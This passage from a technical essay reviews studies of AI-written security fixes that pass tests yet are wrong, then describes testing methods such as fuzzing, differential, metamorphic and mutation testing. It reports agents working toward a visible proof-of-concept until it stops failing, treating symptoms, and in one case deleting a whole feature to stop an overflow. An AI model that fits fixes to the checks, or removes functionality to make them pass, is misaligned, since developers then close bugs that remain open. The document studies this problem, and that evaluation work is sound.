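*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) reports a more precise test with 40 students, who had a median of six years' programming experience. Each student worked on four real bugs, for up to about half an hour per bug. They received no suggestion for one bug, an overfitted patch from a repair tool for another, and correct patches for the other two, one written by a tool and one by the project's developers. Every suggested patch passed all the project's tests. The researchers did not reveal which patches were correct, but they warned all the students that a program can pass its tests and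 still have the bug.

| Suggestion | Correct fix | Overfitted fix | Fix that failed a test | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Overfitted | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct | 83 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last row combines both kinds of correct suggestion. It counts nine attempts twice because the tool and the project's developers had produced the same patch for one bug.

Correct suggestions helped a lot. Overfitted suggestions led 27 of the 40 participants to submit an overfitted fix, compared with 6 when they had no suggestion. The number of correct fixes fell from 15 to 8, but this drop is only weakly significant and could be due to chance.

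The most worrying change is that fewer failures were visible to developers. Without a suggestion, 19 people submitted nothing or a fix that failed a test, so it was clear that the bug still needed work. With an overfitted suggestion, only five did, and most of the others submitted a wrong fix that looked finished. In a real project, a team is likely to close a bug that appears fixed instead of keeping it on the list.

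Haste does not explain this, because people who received overfitted suggestions spent an average of 23.5 minutes on the task, almost as long as the 24.9 minutes they took without help. They also rated those suggestions worse than the correct ones, so they noticed some difference in quality. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that experienced programmers were better at recognising the bad suggestions. *Program Repair* (2022), a comparison of three repair tools with manual debugging, similarly found that participants spent longer on incorrect patches but were still easily misled by them.

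These results allow a rough check on the 1Password researchers' claim that judging a fix takes about as much understanding as writing one. When shown an overfitted fix, 13 of 40 avoided submitting it, and 15 of 40 repaired a bug without help. If judging were much easier than writing, the first number should have been much higher than the second. This is weak evidence, because the study was not designed to compare the two skills and rejecting a suggestion is not the only possible sign of good judgement. But reading ought to work best on easy bugs, and Eladawy and colleagues chose only bugs that they thought a person could fix within half an hour by changing a single place in the code.

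Even researchers who know the right answer can disagree about whether a fix is correct. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, three people judged all 337 of the participants' patches against a written description of the proper fix. They agreed on 283 at first, and disagreed on the rest mostly because they had misunderstood what some patches did. After discussing the disagreements and judging again, they agreed on 326. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) describes manual assessment as error-prone and subjective, with results that depend on the assessor's knowledge and experience.

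### Do explanations make people trust too much?

The repair tools in these experiments supplied code without explanation. A modern AI model also explains, fluently, what was wrong and why the fix works. The explanation might help developers notice mistakes or make them less likely to check.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments on over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output more readily than its accuracy justifies. Perry and colleagues found that 47 people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, yet rated their code as more secure. Serafini and colleagues (2025) rigged a version of ChatGPT to recommend MD5 for passwords and gave it to 76 participants. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame participants' reliance on the bad advice.

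Other results are less alarming. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences in security between code written with and without an assistant, and Asare and colleagues found that an assistant improved security on the harder of two problems. Steenhoek and colleagues observed 17 professionals using an AI tool on their companies' code and concluded that only a quarter of its fixes were useful without significant problems. Many of the tool's fixes contained placeholders instead of working code, which are much easier to spot than a subtle error.

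Most of these studies concerned people writing new code. Biolo and colleagues at the University of Trento have designed an experiment on repairing vulnerabilities. Participants receive a faulty Python program and a description of what it should do, but must find the vulnerability themselves. They fix some programs with an AI model's help and others without. They can run one set of tests as often as they like. When they submit a fix, the researchers also run hidden tests that attack the same weakness in other ways, which helps expose fixes overfitted to the visible tests. The researchers predicted that people with AI help would work faster but submit more fixes that passed the ordinary tests and failed a security test.

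A pilot with eight doctoral students did not support this. The students submitted no overfitted fixes in 16 attempts with GPT-4o mini and two in 16 attempts without it. The sample is far too small to show that AI help is safe. Even if the help made no difference, both overfitted fixes would fall in the unaided group about a quarter of the time. Fixes passed every test in eight of the 16 attempts with the model and seven of the 16 without it.

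The students' accounts of their own behaviour fit the researchers' worry better. They said they understood little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved, so they trusted the model's output with little checking. This did no visible harm in the pilot, perhaps because the model happened to be right or because its mistakes made the ordinary tests fail too. Biolo and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with 60 freelance developers, who will have 30 minutes for each program instead of 20. That would test whether the pilot's result holds, but only for small models and for people who work on the fix themselves instead of reading a finished one.

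These experiments provide little direct evidence about explanations because none of them compared people who saw a fix with an explanation to people who saw the same fix without one. The experiment with the rigged ChatGPT comes closest, and it suggests that bad advice can persuade people even after a warning.

This could easily happen with a fix. The faulty bounds check from the buffer example might come with this explanation: "The old code checked only the length. The new check ensures that the offset and the length together never exceed 16, so the copy cannot run past the end of the buffer." The first sentence is true, but the second is false when the sum wraps round. A developer who doesn't know that integers wrap would find the explanation convincing because it matches their understanding. If the model made the same mistake when it wrote the check, its explanation repeats that mistake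 and gives the developer no independent evidence that the check is correct.

### Checking an explanation line by line

An explanation is more useful if the developer treats it as a set of claims to check. For each reason the AI gives, the developer can ask what has to be true for it to hold, and which line of code makes that true.

In the packet example, the AI might write that freeing the packet is safe because nothing uses it afterwards. The developer can search the project for every place that calls the function and read what happens when it returns `ERROR`. If one of those places also frees the packet, the fix is wrong. The developer can also search for code that stores the packet's address somewhere else. This takes longer than reading the four-line fix, but much of it is searching that needs no special knowledge of security. The search is harder in large programs, which can pass an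 address through many functions or call a function indirectly, so a text search may miss some uses.

The claim about the bounds check is that `off + len` is never greater than 16 when the check allows the copy. The developer can ask what numeric type each value has and what happens when the values are as large as possible. Someone who has never heard of integer wrapping might still discover it by writing a three-line program that adds the two largest values and prints the result.

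An AI model can help with this work by listing the assumptions behind its fix and naming the line that guarantees each one. The developer then has to read those lines. The list may be incomplete, and the model could have overlooked the assumption that matters most, as it would have in the bounds check.

Developers can't check some claims by reading the code. In the wolfSSL case described earlier, the code doesn't show whether zero is the only dangerous value in an ECCSI signature. A developer who doesn't know the mathematics can now ask a specialist a precise question: "Which values besides zero would let an attacker forge a signature here?" The Debian maintainer's question was vaguer and rested on a wrong description of the code. A specialist who receives the precise question along with the code has a better chance of noticing what the fix missed.

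## How often is an AI-written fix wrong even though its tests pass?

A developer who can't judge a fix by reading it can still test it, which takes less knowledge because the computer reports a pass or fail. But wrong fixes often pass. In 2026, three groups of researchers checked AI-written fixes more strictly. Even with the best system in each study, about 20 to 40 per cent of the fixes that had stopped the reported failure did not pass the stricter checks.

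These rates don't apply to bugs in general, because the researchers studied vulnerabilities, mostly ones that crash a program, and one group deliberately chose hard cases.

### How a wrong fix passes

A fix passes the standard check if the patched program builds, the PoC no longer triggers the failure, and the regression suite passes. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that each step establishes little. A successful build shows only that the code is valid, and the PoC covers a single input. The project's developers wrote the regression tests before anyone knew about the bug, and those tests seldom cover the code close to it, since a test that did might have exposed the bug earlier.

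The faulty bounds check from the buffer example, `off + len > 16`, would pass all three steps because neither the PoC nor an ordinary copy makes the sum wrap around.

An AI agent can also run the PoC itself and keep editing until the failure stops. The PoC is then a weaker test of the fix, because the agent has worked towards passing it. Le and colleagues measured this effect on 62 bugs in the programming language Go, using Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older Anthropic model. When the agent saw the PoC's source code, it stopped the failure for 95 per cent of the bugs, up from 69 per cent without it. The share for which it also passed the developers' own tests for the fix rose only from 42 to 48 per cent. So about half of the fixes that stopped the failure still failed the developers' tests, compared with about 40 per cent when the agent had not seen the PoC.

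Researchers recognised the problem long before AI models wrote fixes. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the fixes from three early repair tools in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), and found that nearly all were wrong and most only deleted functionality. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues gave repair tools one set of tests and graded the resulting fixes with another. They called the failures overfitting, a machine-learning term for when a model fits its training examples but does badly on new ones.

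### A crash in one place and a mistake in another

An overfitted fix is especially likely when a program fails far from the mistake. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which a separate component, the virtual machine, carries out. The two have to agree on how to pass arguments, the values a program hands to a function. The compiler puts up to 14 arguments in separate slots, but it packs 15 or more into an array, a kind of list, and puts the array in a single slot.

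The bug, CVE-2022-1276, affects assignments that include a keyword argument, meaning one with a name. Greatly simplified, the code works like this:

```c
/* compiler */
limit = has_keyword ? 13 : 14;
n = count_ordinary_arguments(limit);   /* stops at the limit */
if (has_keyword && n == 14)            /* should be 13 */
    pack_into_array();

/* virtual machine */
if (argc == 15)                        /* assumes a packed array */
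    argv = contents_of_array(argv[0]);
```

The first line lowers the limit to 13 when there is a keyword argument, because that argument and the assigned value bring the total to 15. But the compiler then tests for 14, and since the count stops at 13, it never packs the arguments. The virtual machine receives 15 arguments and runs as if the first slot held an array, so it uses an ordinary value as the array's address. It then reads memory that it shouldn't, and the sanitizer stops the program.

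The mruby developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent left the compiler unchanged and instead made the virtual machine check that the first slot holds an array at the point where the crash occurred. The proof of concept, which assigns to part of a string, no longer causes a crash.

Two problems remain. Other parts of the virtual machine rely on the same assumption without the new check, so a similar assignment to part of an array still reads the wrong memory. Also, if the first argument is itself an array, it passes the check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as though it were the whole list of arguments. The program then continues with the wrong values without crashing, so the sanitizer doesn't report an error.

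A developer who knows nothing about compilers could still have doubted this fix. It stops the virtual machine from misusing a value that isn't an array, but it doesn't address why the value wasn't an array.

Agents often change code near the crash. Shen and colleagues ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 vulnerabilities. In 81 per cent of its fixes, Codex changed a function from the chain of calls in the crash report. That is often the right place. But in 92 cases the projects' developers had fixed the bug outside that chain, and 64 per cent of Codex's fixes for those cases still changed a function in it. All of these fixes stopped the proof of concept (PoC) from triggering the crash.

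### A cautious fix that rejects valid calls

A fix can also stop every crash and still be wrong. PHP, a language that many websites use, has a function called `range` that lists the values between two end points, so that `range(1, 4)` gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. The end points can be numbers or strings of text. Le and colleagues discuss a bug in which the call `range(9.9, [])`, whose second end point is an empty array, crashed PHP. The faulty code worked roughly like this:

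```c
total = type_number(start) + type_number(end);
if (total < 2 * STRING_TYPE_NUMBER)
    treat_as_numbers();
else
    read_as_strings();     /* unsafe unless both are strings */
```

PHP has an internal number for each type of value. The code adds the numbers for the two end points and compares the total with the total for two strings. But different pairs can have the same total, just as 5 + 7 equals 6 + 6. The code therefore treats some mixed pairs as two strings, and PHP tries to read a non-string value as a string.

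The PHP developers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. Le and colleagues compare their fix with a more defensive one, which keeps the addition but inserts a check just before the unsafe access. In outline:

```c
if (!is_string(start) || !is_string(end))
    throw_error();
```

Both fixes stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a call that PHP should accept by converting the string `'0'` to a number and counting down from 9.9. The PHP developers knew this rule and added a test for that exact call along with their fix. Someone who doesn't know the rule could easily prefer the defensive fix because it looks more careful.

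### What stricter tests reveal

Shen and colleagues measured how often incorrect AI-written fixes pass their tests. Their benchmark, PatchBench, contains 213 vulnerabilities from 32 C or C++ projects. They kept only bugs that the projects' developers had fixed outside the chain of calls in the crash report, so an agent could not succeed just by patching the place where the program failed.

Shen and colleagues also wanted to stop agents from repeating fixes from the models' training data. On SEC-bench, about a quarter of the fixes from three leading agents closely resembled the developers' published ones. For PatchBench, they moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, and the share of close matches fell almost to zero. This makes the test more realistic for newly discovered bugs, which have no published fix that a model could have been trained on.

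They tested each fix in three ways. They ran the original PoC. They ran further inputs, found by fuzzing, that trigger the same bug in other ways, typically several dozen for each vulnerability. Finally, they ran harmless inputs and the project's own tests, and compared the program's output with that of a version containing a reference fix that they had checked by hand. Six of the 11 agents show the pattern:

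| Agent and model | Stopped the PoC | Stopped all crashing inputs | Also preserved behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
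| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Codex stopped the PoC for 207 of the 213 bugs, but 81 of those fixes (39 per cent) failed a later test. Sixty-seven of the bugs were not solved by any agent. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 a bug, Codex's success rate rose by only about two percentage points.

The number of PoCs an agent stopped was also a poor guide to which agent to trust. OpenHands stopped far more PoCs with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it produced slightly fewer correct fixes.

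Few of the fixes introduced new memory errors. On average, 96 per cent ran the harmless inputs without a sanitizer report, but only 76 per cent produced the right output and 80 per cent passed the project's tests. A developer who checks only for crashes would therefore miss most of the faulty fixes.

Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex fixes that had failed only the output comparison, to check whether it was rejecting good fixes that behaved slightly differently. They judged all 18 to be wrong. They also found that about 7 per cent of the Codex fixes that passed every test left part of the root cause in place. Allowing for those, Codex's true success rate is closer to 55 per cent than 59.

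PatchBench is harder than ordinary bug fixing. In SEC-bench, which Shen and colleagues did not filter this way, the developers' fix was outside the chain of calls in fewer than a third of cases. An agent would probably do better on a typical memory bug than these figures suggest.

### Can the fix pass the developers' own tests?

Le and colleagues, at Northwestern University, used a less selective set of 112 security bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. In place of a reference program, they used developer's tests, which the project's developers had added with their own fix to record how the code should behave near the bug. The PHP test for `range(9.9, '0')` is one of these. They gave the same agent three Claude models in turn:

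| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the regression suite | Passed the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, the agent's fixes stopped the proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) for 101 bugs, but 33 of those fixes (33 per cent) failed the developer's tests. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* also gives a failure rate of roughly four in ten, which covers all 112 bugs, including those where the agent never stopped the PoC. The 33 per cent figure applies to a developer who has already seen that the PoC no longer triggers the bug.

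The regression suite hardly helped to separate good fixes from bad, because nearly every fix passed it, whichever model wrote the fix. The PoC, by contrast, is useful for rejecting fixes. Across 734 results from the experiments, only one fix passed the developer's tests but failed the PoC.

Some of the fixes that failed may have been acceptable, because a developer's test can be too narrow. For example, it may expect an error message with particular wording. Le and colleagues also found that their system had marked a correct fix as a failure because the agent had edited the same test file as the developers. They changed the system to restore such files before running the tests. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

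Their bugs also came from projects that write tests for their fixes, which many projects don't do. A programmer who publishes as giovannigatti planned to grade AI fixes for 20 vulnerabilities with the maintainers' own tests, then found that many of the official fixes had come without any. A newly discovered bug has no official fix to take a test from, so someone has to write one.

### What do the wrong fixes get wrong?

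The most careful way to find wrong fixes is for experts to read every one. Researchers did this in a study, cited by Shen and colleagues, of bugs from the AI Cyber Challenge. In that contest, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found and patched vulnerabilities without human help. The study examined fixes from Claude Code and from Atlantis, the system of competitor Team Atlanta. Of the fixes that had passed every automatic check, between 16 and 38 per cent were semantically incorrect, meaning they stopped the crash without properly fixing the bug or changed what the program does.

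Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes how members of the team repeated the exercise in early 2026 with newer models. They gave 63 of the contest's bugs to ten combinations of agent and model, including versions of Claude Opus, GPT Codex and Gemini. Each agent had three attempts at a bug and saw the error messages whenever its fix failed to build, failed the project's tests or still crashed. The team then reviewed all 630 results by hand. Among fixes that passed every check, about 20 per cent were wrong with the best combinations and about 40 per cent with the weakest.

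In total, 145 fixes passed the checks but were wrong. The team sorted them by kind, and a few belong to more than one:

| What was wrong | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the root cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Used an unsuitable function or type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of defence | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

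In the largest group, several agents correctly checked for a missing value but then made the function return early and skip work it should still have done. Shen and colleagues found a more drastic example in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, where one agent stopped an overflow by deleting all the code that extracted details about encrypted connections.

Fixes that treated the symptom often gave the program more room, for instance by enlarging a buffer when the real mistake was a calculation that came out one too high. Shen and colleagues found that local checks of this sort were also the most common failure on PatchBench, accounting for 41 of the 81 Codex fixes that stopped the PoC but failed later.

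The kinds of mistake near the bottom of the table are the hardest for a non-specialist to catch, because the code looks like a sensible precaution and it takes knowledge of the project to see why it isn't enough. In a bug based on Wireshark, a program that displays network traffic, many agents used a function called `tvb_reported_length` to decide how much memory to handle. The function returns a length claimed by the packet's sender, who may be an attacker, though its name sounds trustworthy. In another bug, based on the Java logging library Log4j2, many agents allowed lookups over certain network protocols when they should have turned lookups off completely.

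Team Atlanta's figures come from bugs planted for the contest, and the team ran each combination only once. But the reviewers read every fix, cross-checked 456 results and seldom disagreed, so the figures are good evidence that a wrong fix can pass all the usual checks.

### The dispute over complex vulnerabilities

The best-known figures are also the most disputed. For the 1Password study described earlier, Mierczuk and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 fixes for six complex vulnerabilities. They used nine sets of instructions for each vulnerability and three ways of working, from a single attempt to free exploration of the code. They then removed 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the remaining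 6,080:

| Result | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Removed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

These percentages cover all the fixes, including any that a simple test would have rejected, so they can't be compared with the rates above, which cover only fixes that had already stopped a crash.

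More than a third of the fixes in the first two rows were also fragile, according to 1Password. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker could send text that the program ran as code. The models often disabled particular characters, which blocks the known attack. A sound fix replaces the component that runs the text with a restricted one, so other attacks fail too.

Critics have attacked almost every part of the study, including its instructions, some of which deliberately contained a wrong diagnosis or wrong advice about the fix. The researchers did this to imitate developers who misunderstand a bug, so the 26 per cent success rate includes attempts that started from bad guidance. In its account, 1Password notes that others updated the work on 26 October and gives success rates of 31 per cent with correct guidance and 15 per cent with incorrect guidance. *Disinformation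 Pushed by 1Password* (2026), an earlier post on the security blog flyingpenguin, quoted 65.0 and 15.2 per cent from the paper. The two figures for correct guidance are so far apart that they may describe different sets of instructions, and it would be unwise to rely on either. In both accounts, a wrong diagnosis cuts the success rate by at least half, so a developer who passes one to an AI model should expect a worse fix.

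Another objection is that the models ran at default settings. 1Password accepts that its constraints may have limited what the agents could do, and suggests testing whether stronger verification would change the results.

The most serious criticism is of the grading. ChatGPT and Claude graded the fixes, including their own, and flyingpenguin reports that their grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9 per cent of the time. The problem was clearest with Copy Fail, a vulnerability in the Linux kernel. The graders used the kernel's first official fix as their model answer, but that fix contained a small error, which the kernel's developers corrected in the next change. The researchers compared the code directly and found that 248 of 783 AI fixes repeated the error. The graders had flagged only 24 of those. For a bug in the Chromium browser, about 40 per cent of the fixes with the right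 overall design only moved the vulnerability elsewhere, and the graders passed many of these as clean.

Both these known mistakes made the AI fixes look better than they were. That undermines the 26 per cent figure but gives no reason to think the true rate is higher. The graders may also have rejected good fixes for the other four vulnerabilities, and without a reliable recount nobody can tell which kind of error was more common.

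In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026), Hussain adds that the paper contains arithmetic errors and ignores earlier research, including a benchmark from Meta. Hussain also points to a rebuttal by the security company Trail of Bits, "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading", published on 15 September. Trail of Bits has an interest in the dispute because Mierczuk and colleagues had criticised two fixes from its partnership with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in open-source software, described in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Hussain and the paper's three authors all used to work at Trail of Bits. 1Password has published its software and all the fixes, so others can repeat the count.

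Some press reports made the results sound worse than they were. CyberScoop wrote that AI was more likely to produce an exploitable patch or "introduce entirely new bugs" than to close a vulnerability. That is true of these six cases, by 54 per cent to 46, but most of the failed fixes left the old vulnerability in place. The paper reported that 4.5 per cent of fixes added a new vulnerability, though this figure is too low because of the missed errors in Copy Fail.

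Sources also differ on what the 17 per cent figure measures. eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* quotes Hoodlet as saying that, without the fragile fixes, about 17 per cent of the clean group dealt with the underlying problem. 1Password gives 17 per cent as a share of AI-generated patches. 1Password's version fits the other results, because removing a third of the 26 per cent leaves about 17 per cent of all the fixes.

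The study's examples show convincingly that models can repeat an expert's mistake hundreds of times and that other models can miss it, but a developer can't use them to estimate how likely the next fix is to be wrong.

### Do newer models make fewer mistakes?

AI models have improved quickly at fixing bugs. Meta (2025) describes an early system at Google that fixed 15 per cent of the crashes in its test set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly fixed 33 of the 63 contest bugs in 2025, and Team Atlanta's best combinations correctly fixed about 45 in early 2026.

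With newer models, a fix that stops the PoC is also more likely to be right. In the Northwestern study, the share of such fixes that failed the developer's tests fell from 44 per cent with Sonnet 4.0 to 33 per cent with Opus 4.7. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues ran two OpenAI models in the same agent, OpenHands. About 56 per cent of the fixes that stopped the PoC were wrong with GPT-5, and about 41 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

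A developer who runs only the PoC would hardly notice this improvement. GPT-5's fixes already stopped 96 per cent of the PoCs in PatchBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol's stopped 98 per cent. Most of the progress was in the parts of the fix that the PoC doesn't test.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these experiments, and none of the researchers tested Claude Mythos Preview, which found many of the bugs described in earlier sections. The newest models may well have a lower error rate, but their remaining wrong fixes will still pass the usual tests and may be harder to spot.

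### How often do people get fixes wrong?

People also write fixes that pass their tests and turn out to be wrong. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs that users had run into in released versions of four large operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD. Between 15 and 24 per cent of the sampled fixes were wrong, depending on the system. The figure was about 39 per cent for bugs in concurrent code, where several tasks run at once and can interfere with each other.

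Security fixes did better in a later and much larger study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017). It examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects and found that about 7 per cent failed to close the security hole completely and about 5 per cent harmed the software in some other way.

These rates look lower than the rates for AI, but the comparison favors the human fixes. Those had already passed their projects' review and testing, while the researchers judged the AI fixes as the models produced them. Shen and colleagues also picked difficult bugs. The human rates are probably too low as well, because researchers who study old fixes can count only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Shen and colleagues found one unnoticed mistake in a public collection of fixes, which listed a change to the graphics library Skia as the fix for a memory overflow.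 The change had only altered how the test program read its input, which stopped the PoC from working.

The experiment by Eladawy and colleagues, described in the previous section, is a closer comparison because it includes human fixes that nobody had yet reviewed. Students who worked without suggestions produced 21 fixes that passed all the tests, and 6 of those (29 per cent) were overfitted. That rate is within the range for the best AI systems, although the students were fixing easier bugs in code they didn't know.

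Unfamiliarity with the code mattered for professionals too. Yin and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the wrong fixes in their sample came from developers who had never changed the files involved before.

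## Can tests be made stronger when nobody on hand knows the right answer?

The strict tests in the 2026 studies worked because the researchers already had a correct fix. Shen and colleagues compared each patched program with a version they had repaired by hand, and Le and colleagues used tests that came with the official fixes. A developer with a newly reported bug has no such fix or tests.

A developer who doesn't know the right answer can still use a computer to generate millions of test inputs, but not the output each one should give. Researchers call this the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, lists four sources for the answer: a formal specification, material such as documentation or an older version of the program, an obvious failure such as a crash, or a person. If the first three are unavailable, a person has to judge every output,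 and here nobody on hand knows what it should be.

Several methods avoid the problem by checking something easier than the full answer. They can show that a fix is wrong but not that it is right.

### Searching for other inputs that still crash

If the bug makes the program crash, the sanitizer can detect test failures without anyone specifying the correct output. The developer gives the proof-of-concept input to a fuzzer, which repeatedly alters it and runs the patched program on each variant.

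In the buffer example, the PoC has `off` = 8 and `len` = 12. Fuzzers often try the largest value a field can hold, so one might soon change `off` to 4,294,967,295. The sum then wraps around to 11, the faulty check `off + len > 16` allows the copy, and the program crashes. The developer learns that the fix is wrong without needing to know that integers can wrap.

Starting from the PoC helps a fuzzer find more crashing inputs. Shen and colleagues used a fuzzer that follows the PoC's route through the program up to some decision point and then departs from it. In ten minutes, it found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with four for an ordinary fuzzer, which tries to explore the whole program.

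Meta used AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 C and C++ bugs that fuzzers had found, to test fuzzing as a check on AI fixes. In a trial on 113 of the simpler bugs, each AI model wrote a patch that built and stopped the crash for about 60 per cent of them. Meta then fuzzed the patched programs for ten minutes and compared their internal values with those of a correctly fixed program. Patches for only 5 to 11 per cent of the bugs passed both checks.

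Security experts also read 44 patches by the model Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing and accepted only five. The comparison with the correct program rejected 32 of the 39 wrong patches and none of the right ones, so seven wrong patches passed even though Meta had a correct fix to compare them with.

Those models are now old, and Meta's simple tool could change only one function named in the crash report, so a current agent would produce far fewer wrong patches. But fuzzing still misses many wrong patches. On PatchBench, more than a quarter of the Codex fixes that survived every crashing input failed a later check.

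When the fuzzer finds a new crash in the patched program, the cause may be a different bug rather than a failed fix. To check, the developer can run the same input on the old program and compare the two sanitizer reports.

### Comparing the new code with the old

A fuzzer that looks only for crashes won't notice a fix that rejects valid input. Differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results, can help. Here the developer compares the fixed program with the old one, which presumably handled most inputs correctly. The test uses inputs that cause no sanitizer report in the old program, since the fix should seldom change the results for those.

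For the buffer example, the developer could try all 441 pairs in which `off` and `len` are each between 0 and 20. The old code overflows the buffer on 200 of them, so the developer sets those aside. If the AI's fix is the one that mistakenly uses `>=`, it behaves differently from the old code on 21 of the other 241 pairs. In 17 of these, the new code rejects a copy that ends exactly at the end of the buffer, which the old code made safely.

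The other four are copies of zero bytes to a position beyond the buffer. The old code accepted them and did nothing, while the correct fix rejects them, so a difference isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone still has to decide whether it matters, but judging four specific inputs is much easier than judging the whole fix.

The faulty check `off + len > 16` differs from the old code only on the same four pairs. Testing with these small numbers can't distinguish it from the correct fix, so the developer needs to fuzz as well.

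The old program's behaviour can be wrong even when nothing crashes, as in the mruby bug, and a correct fix then has to change it. Shen and colleagues therefore compared the AI fixes with a repaired program instead of the old one.

### Comparing the code with somebody else's

Specialised code often follows a public standard, so other programmers may have written software that does the same job. If two such programs give different results for the same input, at least one is wrong.

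In 2015 Hanno Böck used this idea to find a bug in OpenSSL's modular exponentiation, which raises a number to a power and keeps the remainder after a division. For example, 7³ is 343, which leaves 3 when divided by 10. On his blog, the Fuzzing Project (2015), he describes giving numbers generated by a fuzzer to both OpenSSL and another library, libgcrypt, and stopping whenever the results differed, so he didn't need to know the right answers.

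The other program can be slow and simple. BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, has a test file with a basic implementation of modular exponentiation, which is much easier to understand than the fast code it helps check.

Steinbach, Großschädl and Rønne point out in *Hard-to-Find Bugs in Public-Key Cryptographic Software* that comparing the outputs of independently written programs assumes their programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. The method also doesn't work directly for operations that involve random choices, such as RSA encryption, because two correct programs will produce different outputs.

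Even a good comparison may not settle whether a fix is right. Böck found an input for which another library, MatrixSSL, calculated modular exponentiation wrongly. Its developers then restricted the function to six common sizes of number. Böck's input had a different size, so the function now rejected it, and rerunning it could no longer reveal the bug. In the Fuzzing Project's *Fun with Bignums*, he wrote that the underlying bug was most likely still there, but that he hadn't yet found a failing input of a permitted size. The restriction also stopped MatrixSSL from connecting to sites with unusual key sizes, which rerunning his input would not have revealed either.

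### Checking properties instead of answers

A developer who can't say what the output should be may still know something that must be true of it. Few developers could encrypt a message by hand, for example, but they know that decrypting the result must give back the original message. Property-based testing checks a rule like this on many generated inputs. Metamorphic testing checks whether the outputs for related inputs have the expected relationship to each other.

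The library libsecp256k1, which Bitcoin software uses, has a metamorphic test for its squaring function. Greatly simplified, it works like this:

```c
left  = multiply(x + y, x - y);
right = square(x) - square(y);
assert(left == right);
```

One way to test a squaring function is to check that `(x + y) * (x - y)` equals `square(x) - square(y)`, since school algebra guarantees that the two sides are equal. With `x` = 7 and `y` = 3, both are 40. If the function wrongly gave 48 as the square of 7, the right side would be 39 and the test would fail. But if it added 1 to every square, the two errors would cancel out and the test would pass.

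Checking a property reveals only the mistakes that violate it. The wolfSSL code that reused a nonce, for example, would pass the decryption test. Steinbach and colleagues describe a similar failure in Sony's PlayStation 3, which used the same secret number for more than one signature. Each signature was valid, but hackers could calculate Sony's private key by comparing them.

Test vectors, like those Valsorda used, supply the actual answers. The standard vectors for the hash function SHA-256, for example, include the input `abc`, whose hash begins `ba7816bf`. A developer can check this without knowing how the function works. Some collections also target known mistakes. When someone reports a critical bug in a cryptographic library, new vectors are added to Wycheproof, a collection Google originally developed, so that developers of other libraries can check for the bug too. As Steinbach and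 colleagues note, such vectors can find only bugs that are already public. An AI-found bug may be new, but the vectors could still catch a wrong fix that repeats an old mistake.

### Would the tests notice a wrong fix?

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches bugs. A tool makes small deliberate mistakes in the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version, or mutant. If the tests still pass, they would probably miss a similar mistake in a real fix.

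Suppose the developer has the correct bounds check, `off > 16 || len > 16 - off`, and two tests. The program must reject the PoC and must accept an ordinary copy of 12 bytes to the start of the buffer. Those two tests catch the top two mistakes in this table but miss the other three:

| Deliberate mistake | What goes wrong | Input that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the check | Overflows go through | `off` = 8, `len` = 12 |
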